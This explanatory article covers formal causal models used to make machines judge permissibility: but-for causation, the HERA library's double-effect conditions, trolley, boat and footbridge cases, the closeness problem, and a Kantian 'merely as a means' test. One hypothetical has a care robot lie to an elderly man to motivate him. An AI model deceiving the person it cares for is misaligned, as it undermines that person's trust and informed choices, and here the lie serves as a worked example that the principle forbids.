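# Formal causal models of agency and machine judgements of permissibility

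## Background on causal models, duties and machine ethics

A causal agency model formally describes a choice by listing the actions open to an agent, what each would cause, and what the agent is aiming at. A computer program can check an action in such a model against an ethical principle and return a deontic judgement, which classes the action as permissible, forbidden or obligatory. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, did this for Immanuel Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. This required an extended model, the Kantian causal agency model, which also lists the moral patients (the beings whose treatment counts morally in the situation) and records which actions and consequences affect each of them, for good or ill.

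The work belongs to machine ethics, the attempt to build machines whose own conduct towards people is ethically acceptable. The older field of computer ethics is mostly about what people do with computers.

### Behaving acceptably and reasoning about ethics

Writers on machine ethics often start from the philosopher James Moor's scale of four kinds of agent. The lowest kind in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* is the ethical impact agent, whose actions have good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them. Even a digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. For example, a cash machine must pay out the right amount, and a cockpit device must warn the pilot when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about many situations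 and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Moor recommends aiming for explicit agents because implicit ones are not enough and full ones may never exist. The cash machine acts according to an ethical rule, whereas an explicit agent would act from one, much like Kant's distinction between acting in accordance with duty and acting from duty. Moor's scale is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

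The line between implicit and explicit ethical agents is hard to draw clearly, though. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allowed that the difference may sometimes be only one of degree, and other writers have drawn the line in incompatible places. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield counted his own robot as explicit. The robot simulates the consequences of each possible next action, then chooses an action using hard-coded rules for minimising harm.

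Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, set a stricter standard for explicit ethical agency. In their view, a machine that receives a table of numbers for the possible outcomes and calculates which action scores best is still implicit, much as a calculator is. They count a machine as explicit only if some theory of which actions are ethical predicts its behaviour better than any rival theory does, and nobody can guarantee that it will always choose one of those actions. If its maker can give that guarantee, the machine is implicit, however complex its calculations.

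A program that checks causal agency models could count as either an explicit or an implicit agent. It fits Moor's description of an explicit agent fairly well, because it stores the ethical principle as a formula, separate from any particular situation, and applies it to whatever model it receives. But its verdict follows mechanically from the model, so it seems implicit by the standard of Dyrkolbotn and colleagues. In either case, a person has written down the actions, effects and goals before the program starts.

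### Structural equations and the light switch

The causal part of these models comes from the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern. A causal agency model uses boolean variables, which are either true or false, to represent actions, background conditions and consequences. Whoever describes the situation sets the values of the actions and background conditions, with exactly one action true. A structural equation then determines the value of each consequence from the values of the variables that cause it.

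Lindner and Bentzen introduce the machinery with a person who presses a light switch in order to read a book. There is one action, *press*, one background condition, *bulbBroken*, and two consequences with an equation each:

- lightOn := press and not bulbBroken
- canReadBook := lightOn

The sign := means that the right-hand side causes the left-hand side and not the reverse, so the second line does not imply that being able to read makes the light come on.

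Suppose the agent presses the switch and the bulb is intact, so *press* is true and *bulbBroken* is false. Then "press and not bulbBroken" is true, which makes *lightOn* true, and *canReadBook* takes the same value. (The published text misprints *press* as false here, since its next line relies on *press* being true.) In the other three combinations, where the agent does not press, the bulb is broken, or both, *lightOn* and *canReadBook* are false. The calculation always ends because the equations are not allowed to be circular. It starts with the consequences that depend only on actions and background conditions, then moves to the consequences that depend on those, and so on.

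So far the model only predicts. To find out what caused what, we have to work out what would have happened otherwise, and we do this with interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention as setting a variable's value by overriding its equation and leaving all the other equations unchanged. An intervention can change other variables only if they depend on the one we set. If we set *lightOn* to false while the agent is pressing the switch, as though someone had cut the power, *canReadBook* becomes false, but *press* stays true because no equation makes it depend on *lightOn*.

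A but-for cause is an event without which the effect would not have occurred in the given situation. Lindner and Bentzen define it with two conditions. For y to be a but-for cause of φ, both must actually be true, and an intervention that makes y false must make φ false as well. In symbols, with M for the model, w for the situation and M[¬y] for the model after the intervention:

- M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ
- M[¬y], w ⊨ ¬φ

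When the agent has pressed the switch and can read, *press* and *canReadBook* are both true, so the first condition holds. If *press* is set to false, *lightOn* becomes false, and so does *canReadBook*. The second condition therefore holds too, which makes pressing a but-for cause of being able to read. If the bulb had been broken, the first condition would have failed, since the agent could not have read.

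If *bulbBroken* is set to true, the light goes out, so the bulb's being intact is as much a but-for cause of the reading as the pressing is. The but-for test therefore does not single out what the agent contributed. *press* counts as something the agent does because it is in the list of actions.

### Where the but-for test fails

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when an effect has a backup cause. In Lindner and Bentzen's example, someone shoots a person who is already about to die of poison. The model is death := shot or poisoned, with both true. *Death* stays true if only one of them is made false, so neither is a but-for cause, although the death plainly had a cause. Only the disjunction "shot or poisoned" passes the test, and the definition does not admit disjunctions as causes. A program meant to judge killings would therefore leave out the death if it considered only the but-for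 effects of pulling the trigger.

Philosophers have known of this difficulty for decades, and more refined definitions exist. Under one based on Halpern's work and set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a cause is any member of the smallest set of variables that must change together for the effect to disappear, with other variables held at their actual values if necessary. Here that set is the shot and the poison together, so the shot now counts as a cause. But the poison counts equally, even if the bullet killed the victim before the poison could. To separate them, a modeller would have to add variables for how the person died. No definition so far matches ordinary intuition in every case. Lindner and Bentzen keep the simple test because their own examples contain no backup causes.

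The need for extra variables is one example of how causal judgements depend on the choice of model. Halpern and Pearl point out in *Causes and Explanations* that C can cause E in one model but not in a closely related model of the same events. They regard this as an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model better represents the world. Lawyers routinely argue about causes in this way. The dependence is more troubling for a machine that has to reach a moral verdict, because the machine may have only one model, and the choice of variables may already have determined the answer.

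### Permissible, forbidden and obligatory

The three deontic terms are interdefinable, so a program needs only one of them. Starting from permission:

- an act is forbidden if it is not permissible;
- an act is obligatory if it is not permissible to omit it.

One could equally start from obligation, so that an act is forbidden if omitting it is obligatory, and permissible if omitting it is not obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces this scheme back to medieval thought, along with the division of all acts into obligatory, forbidden and optional ones, which the agent may either do or omit. If a model lists several actions, omitting one means doing another, so an action is obligatory when every alternative to it is forbidden.

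The threefold division assumes that obligations never conflict. Suppose a program judges each action separately and finds both acting and refraining forbidden. By the definitions above, both are then also obligatory, and the agent will do wrong whichever it chooses. The logic of a yes-or-no permissibility check does not rule out such dilemmas. Whether they can occur depends on the ethical principle, and some principles do produce them.

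### Kant's two formulas and two kinds of duty

Kant held that morality rests on a single principle, the categorical imperative, which binds all rational agents regardless of what they want. He stated it in several ways in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), two of which are relevant here.

Kant's formula of universal law requires agents to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will as universal laws. A maxim is the principle an agent acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* gives its general form as "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is a type of act, C a type of circumstance and E an end.

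The formula of humanity is that one must never treat a person, oneself included, merely as a means, but always also as an end. The word "merely" matters because people constantly and innocently use one another as means. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of transport, just as a rider uses a horse. The difference is that the passenger owes the driver treatment that the driver could rationally consent to, such as payment of the agreed fare.

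An end is usually something a person sets out to bring about, such as losing weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, humanity in this formula is first an end in another sense, as a limit on what anyone may do in pursuit of other goals. It is also something to cultivate in oneself and to further in others. A formal model that represents ends as consequences the agent aims to produce therefore depends on a particular reading of Kant.

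Kant claimed that his formulas state the same law. Scholars disagree about what that means, and Lindner and Bentzen take no position on it.

Kant also distinguished two kinds of duty. A strict duty, which he also called perfect, rules out particular acts. A wide or imperfect duty requires a person to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others, and leaves latitude in how and when to pursue it. Strict duties have the form "never do this" and wide ones the form "do this sometimes and to some extent". Both kinds can be owed to oneself or to other people, and Kant gave one example of a violation for each combination:

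- suicide to escape suffering (a strict duty to oneself);
- borrowing money on a false promise to repay it (a strict duty to others);
- leaving one's talents unused (a wide duty to oneself);
- refusing to help people in need (a wide duty to others).

A section heading in Kant's *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* states that ethics supplies laws for the maxims of actions, not for the actions themselves. This makes wide duties awkward for a program that takes one action and returns one verdict. Refusing a single request for help may not be wrong, but adopting a policy of never helping is, and a single refusal may not reveal whether the person has such a policy.

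### Why causal models looked suited to the task

Many moral principles depend on how an outcome comes about as well as on what it is. A utilitarian needs only a list of results, because utilitarianism judges actions by the total good they produce. The principle of double effect also requires knowing how a harm comes about, because it allows a proportionate harm as a side effect but never as a means. Kant's formula of humanity also depends on what counts as a means, which Kant explained in nearly causal terms as what makes possible the action whose effect is the end. Lindner and Bentzen give this as their reason for choosing causal models, which they call "fitting for the means-end reasoning" at the centre of the formula.

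A small addition to the light switch example shows the advantage, though it is not in their paper. Suppose the agent has a roommate asleep in the same room, and we add the equation *roommateWakes := lightOn*. Pressing the switch now has three results: the light is on, the roommate is awake and the agent can read. A list doesn't distinguish between these results, but interventions do. If we set *roommateWakes* to false and leave everything else alone, the agent can still read, so waking the roommate was a side effect. If we set *lightOn* to false, the agent can no longer read, so the light was a means.

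The same description can also be used with several principles. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents a software library that assesses causal agency models by utilitarianism, the principle of double effect and a principle inspired by the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Pareto's idea was that one option beats another if it is better in some respect and worse in none. If two principles give different judgements of the same model, the difference must come from the principles, because the facts are identical.

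The equations do not contain the agent's purpose, however. Someone who presses the switch to wake the roommate acts under the same equations, but waking the roommate is then the goal and the chance to read is a side effect. Causal agency models therefore include a goal set for each action, which the modeller has to specify. It contains the consequences that the agent acts to bring about.

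## The trolley, the boat and the lying robot under the principle of double effect

Causal agency models included the agent's intentions from the start, because the principle of double effect depends on them. Bentzen formalised that principle in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016). His method determines whether double effect permits an action by checking whether a certain formula is true, and he tried it on a dilemma that Winfield and colleagues had studied in robots. His companion abstract, *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (2016), combined Pearl's causal graphs with a logic of agency associated with John Horty, and represented intentions as sets of consequences. He also suggested different principles for different settings: a Pareto rule for most civilian robots, double effect for disasters and war, and plain utilitarianism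 only in very remote cases.

A year later Lindner and colleagues built double effect into their HERA library, whose name stands for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents".

### The model and the five conditions

A causal agency model in HERA is a tuple (A, C, F, I, u, W):

- A is the set of actions.
- C is the set of consequences.
- F contains a structural equation for each consequence.
- I contains a set of intentions for each action.
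- u assigns a utility, a whole number, to each action and consequence. A consequence that fails to occur can have a utility too.
- W is the set of options, each of which makes exactly one action true.

An intention set always includes the action itself. Its other members must be things the action influences, and the set cannot contain both a consequence and its negation. Without the action, the set has the same role as the goal set in the later Kantian models.

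Write I(c) for "the agent intends c", and c ⇝ d for "c is a but-for cause of d". A direct consequence of an action is anything of which the action is a but-for cause. Double effect then permits an action a if all five of these conditions hold:

1. The act itself is good or indifferent: u(a) ≥ 0.
2. The agent intends nothing bad: for every c, if I(c) then u(c) ≥ 0.
3. The agent intends something good: for some c, I(c) and u(c) > 0.
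4. Nothing bad is a means to something good: there are no c and d such that c ⇝ d, u(c) < 0 and u(d) > 0.
5. The good outweighs the bad: the utilities of the direct consequences of a add up to more than 0.

These conditions follow the Catholic tradition fairly closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a four-part version by Joseph Mangan from 1949, and HERA's list is essentially that version with the condition on intentions split in two. Mangan required a "proportionately grave reason" for allowing the harm, whereas in HERA any surplus above zero is enough. Another traditional version adds that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. HERA's conditions apply to one action at a time, so they include no such requirement. A bystander who diverts a trolley onto someone would pass all five even if a working brake were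 within reach.

### Three dilemmas

In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch, which sends it onto a side track where it will kill one. The equations are:

- oneDies := throwSwitch
- fiveDie := not throwSwitch

The one death has utility −1 and the five deaths −5. If those deaths do not occur, the utilities are +1 and +5. The bystander intends to throw the switch and to prevent the five deaths. Throwing a switch is indifferent in itself, the intended result is good, and the direct consequences have a total utility of −1 + 5 = 4, so conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5 hold. Condition 4 also holds, because the five still survive if *oneDies* is set to false while the switch stays thrown, as if the one person had jumped clear. In the model, their survival depends only on the switch. The one death is therefore a side effect, and double effect permits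 the action.

The lying dilemma concerns a care robot whose job is to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise and eat healthily. Mr Smith is unmotivated, so the robot tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. This is false, but it works:

- falseBelief := lie
- motivated := falseBelief
- exercises := motivated
- healthy := exercises

The false belief has utility −1, health +5 and ill health −5. The robot intends only Mr Smith's health. Conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5 again hold, with utilities summing to 4. But if we set *falseBelief* to false, Mr Smith is no longer motivated, does not exercise and does not become healthy. The false belief is a but-for cause of his health, which makes it a bad means to a good end, so the lie is impermissible under condition 4.

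The lie does not violate condition 2, because HERA's intention set for it leaves out the false belief. The program therefore has to find the means by intervention. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) counts an agent as strictly intending both the ends and the means of an action. In her sense the robot does intend the false belief, so condition 2 would also rule out the lie.

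Lindner and colleagues describe a second way to model the lie, which assigns the −1 to the act of lying instead of the false belief. The lie then violates condition 1 but no longer violates condition 4, because the false belief is now indifferent. The verdict is the same, but a robot justifying it would give a different reason.

In the boat dilemma, an overweight boat is about to sink. If the crew throws the biggest person into the sea, the boat stays afloat and the other three people survive. The biggest person dies in either case:

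- sinks := not throwMan
- bigManDies := throwMan or sinks
- threeDie := sinks

His death has a utility of −1 and his survival +1, while the deaths of the three have a combined utility of −3 and their survival +3. The crew intends to save the three.

HERA gives these verdicts on the three dilemmas:

| Principle | Throw switch | Refrain | Throw man | Refrain | Lie | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
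| Utilitarian | permissible | forbidden | permissible | forbidden | permissible | forbidden |
| Double effect | permissible | not applicable | permissible | not applicable | forbidden | not applicable |
| Pareto | permissible | permissible | permissible | forbidden | permissible | permissible |

The utilitarian row comes from adding up the utilities of everything that holds under each option. In the trolley case, throwing the switch scores 4 and refraining scores −4. In the boat case, throwing the man overboard scores 2 and refraining scores −4.

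The Pareto principle permits an option unless another one dominates it, by being better in some respect and worse in none. In the trolley case, throwing the switch does not dominate refraining, because the person on the side track survives only if the bystander refrains. Refraining does not dominate throwing the switch either, so the principle permits both. In the boat case, refraining has no good consequences, and the one bad consequence of throwing the man overboard, his death, happens even if the crew refrains. Throwing him overboard therefore dominates refraining, so the principle forbids the crew to refrain.

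Double effect does not apply to refraining in HERA, because refraining is a separate action variable that appears in none of the equations and so causes nothing. Lindner and colleagues intend this, since in their models refraining may let harm happen but never directly causes it. In their prose, however, they sometimes call refraining permissible under double effect, on the ground that it has no consequences.

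That is a contested moral position, and here it depends on a choice of notation. Suppose a modeller wrote *fiveDie := refrain* instead of *fiveDie := not throwSwitch*. The bystander always either throws the switch or refrains, so both equations predict the same deaths. But with the first equation, refraining would be a but-for cause of five deaths, its direct consequences would add up to −5, and condition 5 would forbid it.

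### Did the crew cause the man's death?

It is surprising that the table lists throwing the man overboard as permissible, since the crew seems to kill one person as a way of saving three. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the throw appears to violate condition 4. They reply that the throw is not a but-for cause of the man's death, because without it the boat would have sunk and he would have drowned with everyone else.

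Philosophers call this pattern pre-emption. It resembles the case of the shot and the poison, where the but-for test failed because of a backup cause. If the permission resulted from the same failure, a better definition of cause should remove the permission.

The refined definition based on Halpern's work does count the throw as a cause of the man's death. The boat did not sink, so we hold *sinks* at its actual value, false. If we then set *throwMan* to false, the man lives.

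But the verdict stays the same. His death now belongs among the direct consequences of the throw, so the sum in condition 5 falls from 3 to 2, still above zero. Condition 4 forbids the throw only if his death causes something good, and *bigManDies* does not appear on the right-hand side of any equation. So if we set it to false and hold any other variables we like at their actual values, the boat still floats and the three still survive. No definition of cause that works through the equations can make his death a means to anything. Pre-emption explains why the death drops out of the sum in condition 5, but the throw would pass condition 4 even without pre-emption.

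It passes because the model separates the man's death from his leaving the boat. That is a natural way to describe the situation. The boat floats because it is lighter, and it would float just as well if he were bobbing beside it in a lifejacket. But another modeller could use a single variable for what happens to him in the water:

- drownsOverboard := throwMan
- sinks := not drownsOverboard
- threeDie := sinks

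His drowning on board if the boat sinks would be a separate variable. If we set *drownsOverboard* to false in this model, the boat sinks and the three die. The drowning is now a means of saving them, so condition 4 forbids the throw, even though nothing about the boat or the sea has changed. The pre-emption has also gone, because without the throw he would not have drowned overboard.

### The footbridge and the problem of closeness

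The same thing happens in a much more famous case, where a trolley is heading for five people and the only way to stop it is to push a big man off a footbridge into its path, which will kill him. Most people who accept throwing the switch reject the push. Defenders of double effect have long claimed to explain this difference by saying that the man's death is a means, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect.

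In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel model the footbridge as part of their work on sequences of actions. Their variable for the big man has two values, "on bridge" and "dead on track". If we delete the effect "dead on track" from the push, the man is still on the bridge, nothing blocks the trolley and the five die. His death on the track is therefore a means to saving them, and condition 4 forbids the push. They also give pushing a utility of −1, so it fails condition 1.

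Now split the value in two, which they do not do:

- onTrack := push
- bigManDies := onTrack
- fiveDie := not onTrack

If *bigManDies* is set to false, the man is still on the track and the trolley still stops, so his death is a side effect. Conditions 2 to 5 hold. Only condition 1 forbids the push, and only because someone has assigned pushing a value of −1.

It gets worse for the principle if we describe the switch in the same detail:

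- trolleyOnSideTrack := throwSwitch
- oneDies := trolleyOnSideTrack
- fiveDie := not trolleyOnSideTrack

The equations for the switch and the footbridge are the same except for the names, and the intentions and the utilities of the consequences match too. Any test that uses only this information must therefore permit both or forbid both, however sophisticated its definition of cause.

Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of closeness, and it is much older than HERA. Foot illustrated it with a party of explorers trapped in a cave because a fat man is stuck in its mouth. Floodwater is rising behind him, and the explorers have a stick of dynamite. They might argue that they do not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought that supporters of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would have considerable difficulty saying where to draw the line.

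Jonathan Bennett sharpened the point with the example of a terror bomber, who kills civilians to demoralise the enemy. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) reports his argument that the bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. If they then came back to life, the plan would still have worked, so the bomber may intend only that they seem dead. *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) applies the same reasoning to the footbridge. If people intend only those effects that explain why they act, the pusher intends the man to be in front of the trolley and to stop it, but would be delighted if he got up unhurt.

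*Plans and their Accomplishment* has an example that does not depend on miracles. A magnate tells you to break into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see, which turns out to be the zookeeper. You protest that you intended to kill a mammal, and that it didn't matter to you that this one was human.

### How finely should a modeller divide effects?

Foot's own response was that we can't treat one event under two descriptions as two events, one intended and the other not. She thought that even if crushing a skull and causing a death were two events, they would be "much too close" for double effect to distinguish.

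A modeller could turn part of this into a rule that two effects get separate variables only if one could occur without the other. The rule would not allow separate variables for the man being blown to pieces and his death, because nobody could survive being blown to pieces. But Foot's explorers might also say that they wanted "only to blast him out of the cave", and a man could conceivably survive that. A man pushed in front of a trolley could also conceivably survive stopping it, so the rule would allow the separate variables for stopping the trolley and dying that make the push permissible.

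The alternative is to count anything close enough to an intended means as intended too, but the equations contain no measure of closeness. If "close" just means that the harm is certain to follow from the means, the death on the side track is as close to diverting the trolley as the big man's death is to putting him on the track. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, tries to answer the objection but acknowledges that a criterion of closeness is extremely difficult to specify.

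Some defenders of double effect accept the narrow reading of intention and its consequences. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes someone whose only defence against a potentially lethal attacker is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Recent followers of Aquinas hold that this person can intend only to incapacitate the attacker while foreseeing that the flames will kill him. A program built on this view could justifiably use finely divided models, but it could not use condition 4 to explain why the push is wrong.

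Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid the question of closeness. His version of double effect counts against what he called direct agency, in which the agent intends to affect someone and that person is harmed as a result, whether or not the agent intends the harm. The pusher uses the big man's presence on the track, and the man dies from it, so the push is direct agency however we divide up the effects. The bystander at the switch has no use for the person on the side track, so that killing is indirect. The crew need that particular man out of the boat, so throwing him overboard seems to be direct as well.

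This reply is the most promising for a modeller, because it no longer matters whether "on track" and "dead" are one variable or two. Fitzpatrick also finds that it fits people's judgements best. But it would change the form of HERA's verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn held that direct agency needs a greater benefit to justify it, not that it is always wrong. Condition 4 would therefore have to become a weight in the calculation instead of a flat prohibition.

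Fischer and colleagues doubt that Quinn avoided the problem of closeness. In their counterexample, Jack wants to ask Mary out and finds Sam sitting in the part of the library where she will be. To get rid of Sam, Jack lies to him about some music at the coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way there. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purposes, and Sam died as a result, so this is direct agency, even though Jack did not aim at anything seriously bad.

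Quinn could reply that the harm must come from the aspect of Sam's involvement that was useful to Jack. Jack needed Sam out of the library, but the drive to the coffeehouse killed him. On this reading, though, the principle no longer counts against the terror bomber either, because only the appearance of deaths was useful to her and the harm came from the real ones. For the principle to count against the bomber but not Jack, we need to know how close the useful aspect must be to the harm, which is the question Quinn wanted to avoid.

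The dispute is still open. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* surveys formulations of the objection and argues that the strongest, a dilemma, remains unsolved. For now, HERA's modellers have to decide for themselves how finely to divide the effects, and that decision can determine the verdict in the boat and footbridge cases.

### When the robot is unsure what is good

So far every utility has been certain. Lindner and colleagues allow for uncertainty with doxastic causal agency models ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). A doxastic model is a set of ordinary causal agency models, each with a probability. A robot's degree of belief that a principle permits an action is the total probability of the models in which the principle permits it.

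Their example is the "cake or death" problem, which comes from Stuart Armstrong. A robot can either bake people a cake or kill three of them, and it does not know which is morally good. There are four models. A cake is worth +1 if cakes are good and −1 if they are bad, and the three deaths are worth +3 or −3:

| Model | Cake | Three deaths | Initial belief | After praise for a cake | After a sanction for a death |
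|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | −1 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| M2 | +1 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| M3 | −1 | +3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| M4 | +1 | +3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The robot learns by watching people praise or sanction things. It assumes the probability of seeing praise for something is 0.8 if the thing is good and 0.2 otherwise, and the reverse for sanctions. When it sees someone praise a cake, it multiplies its belief in M2 and M4 by 0.8 and its belief in M1 and M3 by 0.2, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It then sees someone sanction a death and updates in the same way.

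The three principles turn these beliefs into different degrees of confidence. In each cell below, the first number is the belief that baking is permissible and the second the belief that killing is:

| Principle | Initially | After praise for a cake | After a sanction for a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.20 |
| Double effect | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.20 |
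| Pareto | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.96 / 0.36 |

The utilitarian robot learns nothing useful from the praise. It permits baking only when baking is the better of the two options, which is true in M1 and M2, and the praise raises the probability of one of these models exactly as much as it lowers the probability of the other. Knowing that cake is good doesn't help, because killing might be even better. Lindner and colleagues point out that psychologists could test this prediction about utilitarians.

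The Pareto principle's high figure for baking, 0.96, is not very reassuring, because the principle also permits killing in some models. It permits baking in every model except M3, while killing gets a final figure of 0.36. Of that 0.36, 0.16 comes from M1, in which both the deaths and the cake are bad. Killing causes three deaths but no cake, and baking causes a cake but no deaths. Neither option dominates the other, so the principle permits both.

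In principle, a doxastic model could also represent doubt about how to divide up effects. A modeller could include both the one-variable and the two-variable footbridge and give each a probability of 0.5. If pushing is indifferent in itself, the robot's degree of belief that double effect permits the push would then be 0.5. But the robot could not revise that number by watching more trolleys, because both models predict the same deaths.

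### A test that removes people

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017), published in the same year as HERA, expresses the principle in a much richer logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus. This logic has operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do at a given time. A theorem prover tries to derive each condition from axioms about the situation. The conditions largely match HERA's, except that the net benefit must exceed a chosen threshold instead of zero. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also wanted to require that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, but they left this for later because it needs difficult counterfactual reasoning.

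Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define a means differently from HERA, and the difference bears on closeness. HERA switches off an effect and checks whether the good result still occurs. They instead delete every axiom that mentions the people and objects involved in the effect. In their footbridge case, this removes the big man. Without him nothing stops the trolley and the people on the track die, so his death is a means. In their switch case, it removes the person on the side track. The trolley still turns onto the side track and the others live, so that death is a side effect. Splitting "dead on track" into two effects makes no difference, because both parts mention the same man.

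They simulated both cases with two people on the main track, a utility of −1 for each death and a threshold of 0.5. The program permitted the switch but rejected the push, which failed only the condition about means. Each case took 38 or 39 formulas, and each simulation of the action took about a second.

The authors call the definition "far from perfect", and counterexamples are easy to find. Suppose the bystander asks a colleague to pull the lever, and she sprains her wrist doing so. If we remove her, nobody pulls the lever and the people on the track die. The sprain therefore counts as a means of saving them, although it contributed nothing. The boat case has the opposite problem. If we remove the biggest man, the boat is never overweight and the other three are never in danger. His death therefore counts as a side effect, and the test permits the crew to throw him overboard.

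Govindarajulu and Bringsjord are also more explicit than the work on HERA about where intentions come from. They imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do it whenever it can. The cars have the same options and utilities and do the same thing, but only the car without that intention complies with double effect. A checker therefore needs access to a system's intentions, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think a complete black box cannot be verified. Asking such a system what it intends would mean trusting its answer. The problem does not come up in HERA, because the modeller writes the intentions down.

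Removing a person from the story requires a formalism that represents people, and HERA's does not. *oneDies* and *fiveDie* are variables with numbers attached, and the program has no record of who dies. Lindner and colleagues name this as a limitation, since some principles depend on whether the people an action harms also benefit from it. In the lying dilemma, Mr Smith has both the false belief and the better health, but the model contains only a −1 and a +5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives surgeons who amputate limbs to save lives as an example of people who cause harm as a means while properly regretting it. If a HERA model lists the loss of the leg as bad and as the cause of the patient's survival, condition 4 forbids the operation, just as it would forbid taking the leg to save someone else.

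## The Kantian causal agency model and treating a person merely as a means

HERA's earlier models do not record whom an action affects. Lindner and Bentzen add this information and use it to define treating someone merely as a means.

They call the result a "rational reconstruction" of Kant's central ideas and do not claim it is the correct interpretation of Kant. They wanted a definition explicit enough for a program to apply to a particular action. As they understand it, the core of the formula of humanity is that an action's goal must include every rational being the action affects.

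### What the model contains

A Kantian causal agency model is a tuple (A, B, C, F, G, P, K, W). As in HERA's earlier models, A, C and F are the actions, consequences and structural equations. The other parts are:

- B is the set of background conditions, such as *bulbBroken*.
- G contains a goal set for each action.
- P is the set of moral patients, including the agent.
- K is the affect relation. Each entry in it names an action or consequence, a patient, and a sign, + or −.
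- W is the set of situations. Each one fixes which background conditions hold and makes exactly one action true.

K takes the place of the utilities in HERA's earlier models. In the light switch example, the entry (*lightOn*, roommate, −) would mean that the light affects the sleeping roommate badly. K records whether an effect is good or bad but not how large it is, so a bruise and a death both get a minus. The model therefore cannot represent one person's loss as small compared with another's gain.

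K also covers only effects that the agent knows about. If an action harms someone in a way the agent did not know about, the agent has not used that person. Lindner and Bentzen give the example of a reader who feels affected by their paper.

### The definitions of end and means

An action treats a patient p as an end if two conditions hold:

1. At least one goal of the action affects p positively.
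2. No goal of the action affects p negatively.

Only goals count here. A person who benefits from a side effect is not an end of the action, however large the benefit.

Lindner and Bentzen found "treated as a means" harder to define, so they give two definitions and let the modeller choose. Here c ⇝ d again means that c is a but-for cause of d, and v ▷ p means that v affects p, positively or negatively.

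- **Reading 1:** an action a treats p as a means if there is some v, either a itself or a consequence, such that a ⇝ v, v ▷ p, and v ⇝ g for some goal g.
- **Reading 2:** an action a treats p as a means if there is some v, either a itself or a consequence, such that a ⇝ v and v ▷ p.

Under Reading 1, whatever affects the person must also help bring about a goal. Reading 2 drops that requirement and covers everyone the agent knowingly affects. Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is closer to ordinary usage, and Reading 2 is closer to what some people expect of Kantian ethics.

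An action is permissible if and only if it treats as an end everyone it treats as a means. Formally, Means(p) → End(p) must hold for every patient p.

Lindner and Bentzen's test requires less than Kant did, because it requires an action to treat a person as an end only if the action also treats them as a means. Kant held that we must always treat people as ends, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* notes that he thought a person could do wrong by expressing contempt for someone without using them.

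Reading 1 also relies on the but-for definition counting every true variable as a cause of itself. Suppose someone kills purely out of malice, so that the victim's death is the only goal, and K attaches the harm to the death. The death affects the victim and, being the goal, trivially causes the goal. The victim therefore counts as a means, and the test forbids the killing. If v and g had to be different variables, the victim would not count as a means and Reading 1 would permit the murder.

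### Amputation and suicide

The amputation model has one equation, *survives := amputate*. In K, amputating affects Bob negatively and surviving affects him positively. The goal is that he survives. The operation affects Bob and causes the goal, so it treats him as a means under both readings. It also treats him as an end, because the goal benefits him and no goal harms him. The operation is therefore permissible under the test.

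HERA's version of double effect forbids the same operation. If the surgeon took Carol's leg to save Bob, the Kantian test would also forbid the operation, because Carol would be a means to a goal that does not benefit her.

The suicide model is almost identical. Bob is in severe pain and wants to die:

- Equation: *dead := suicide*
- Affect relation: *suicide* affects Bob, +
- Goal: *dead*

The act affects Bob and causes the goal, so it treats him as a means. But K has no entry for how death affects him, so no goal affects him positively. He is therefore treated as a means but not as an end, so the test forbids suicide under both readings. Changing the plus to a minus makes no difference, because neither definition of means depends on the sign.

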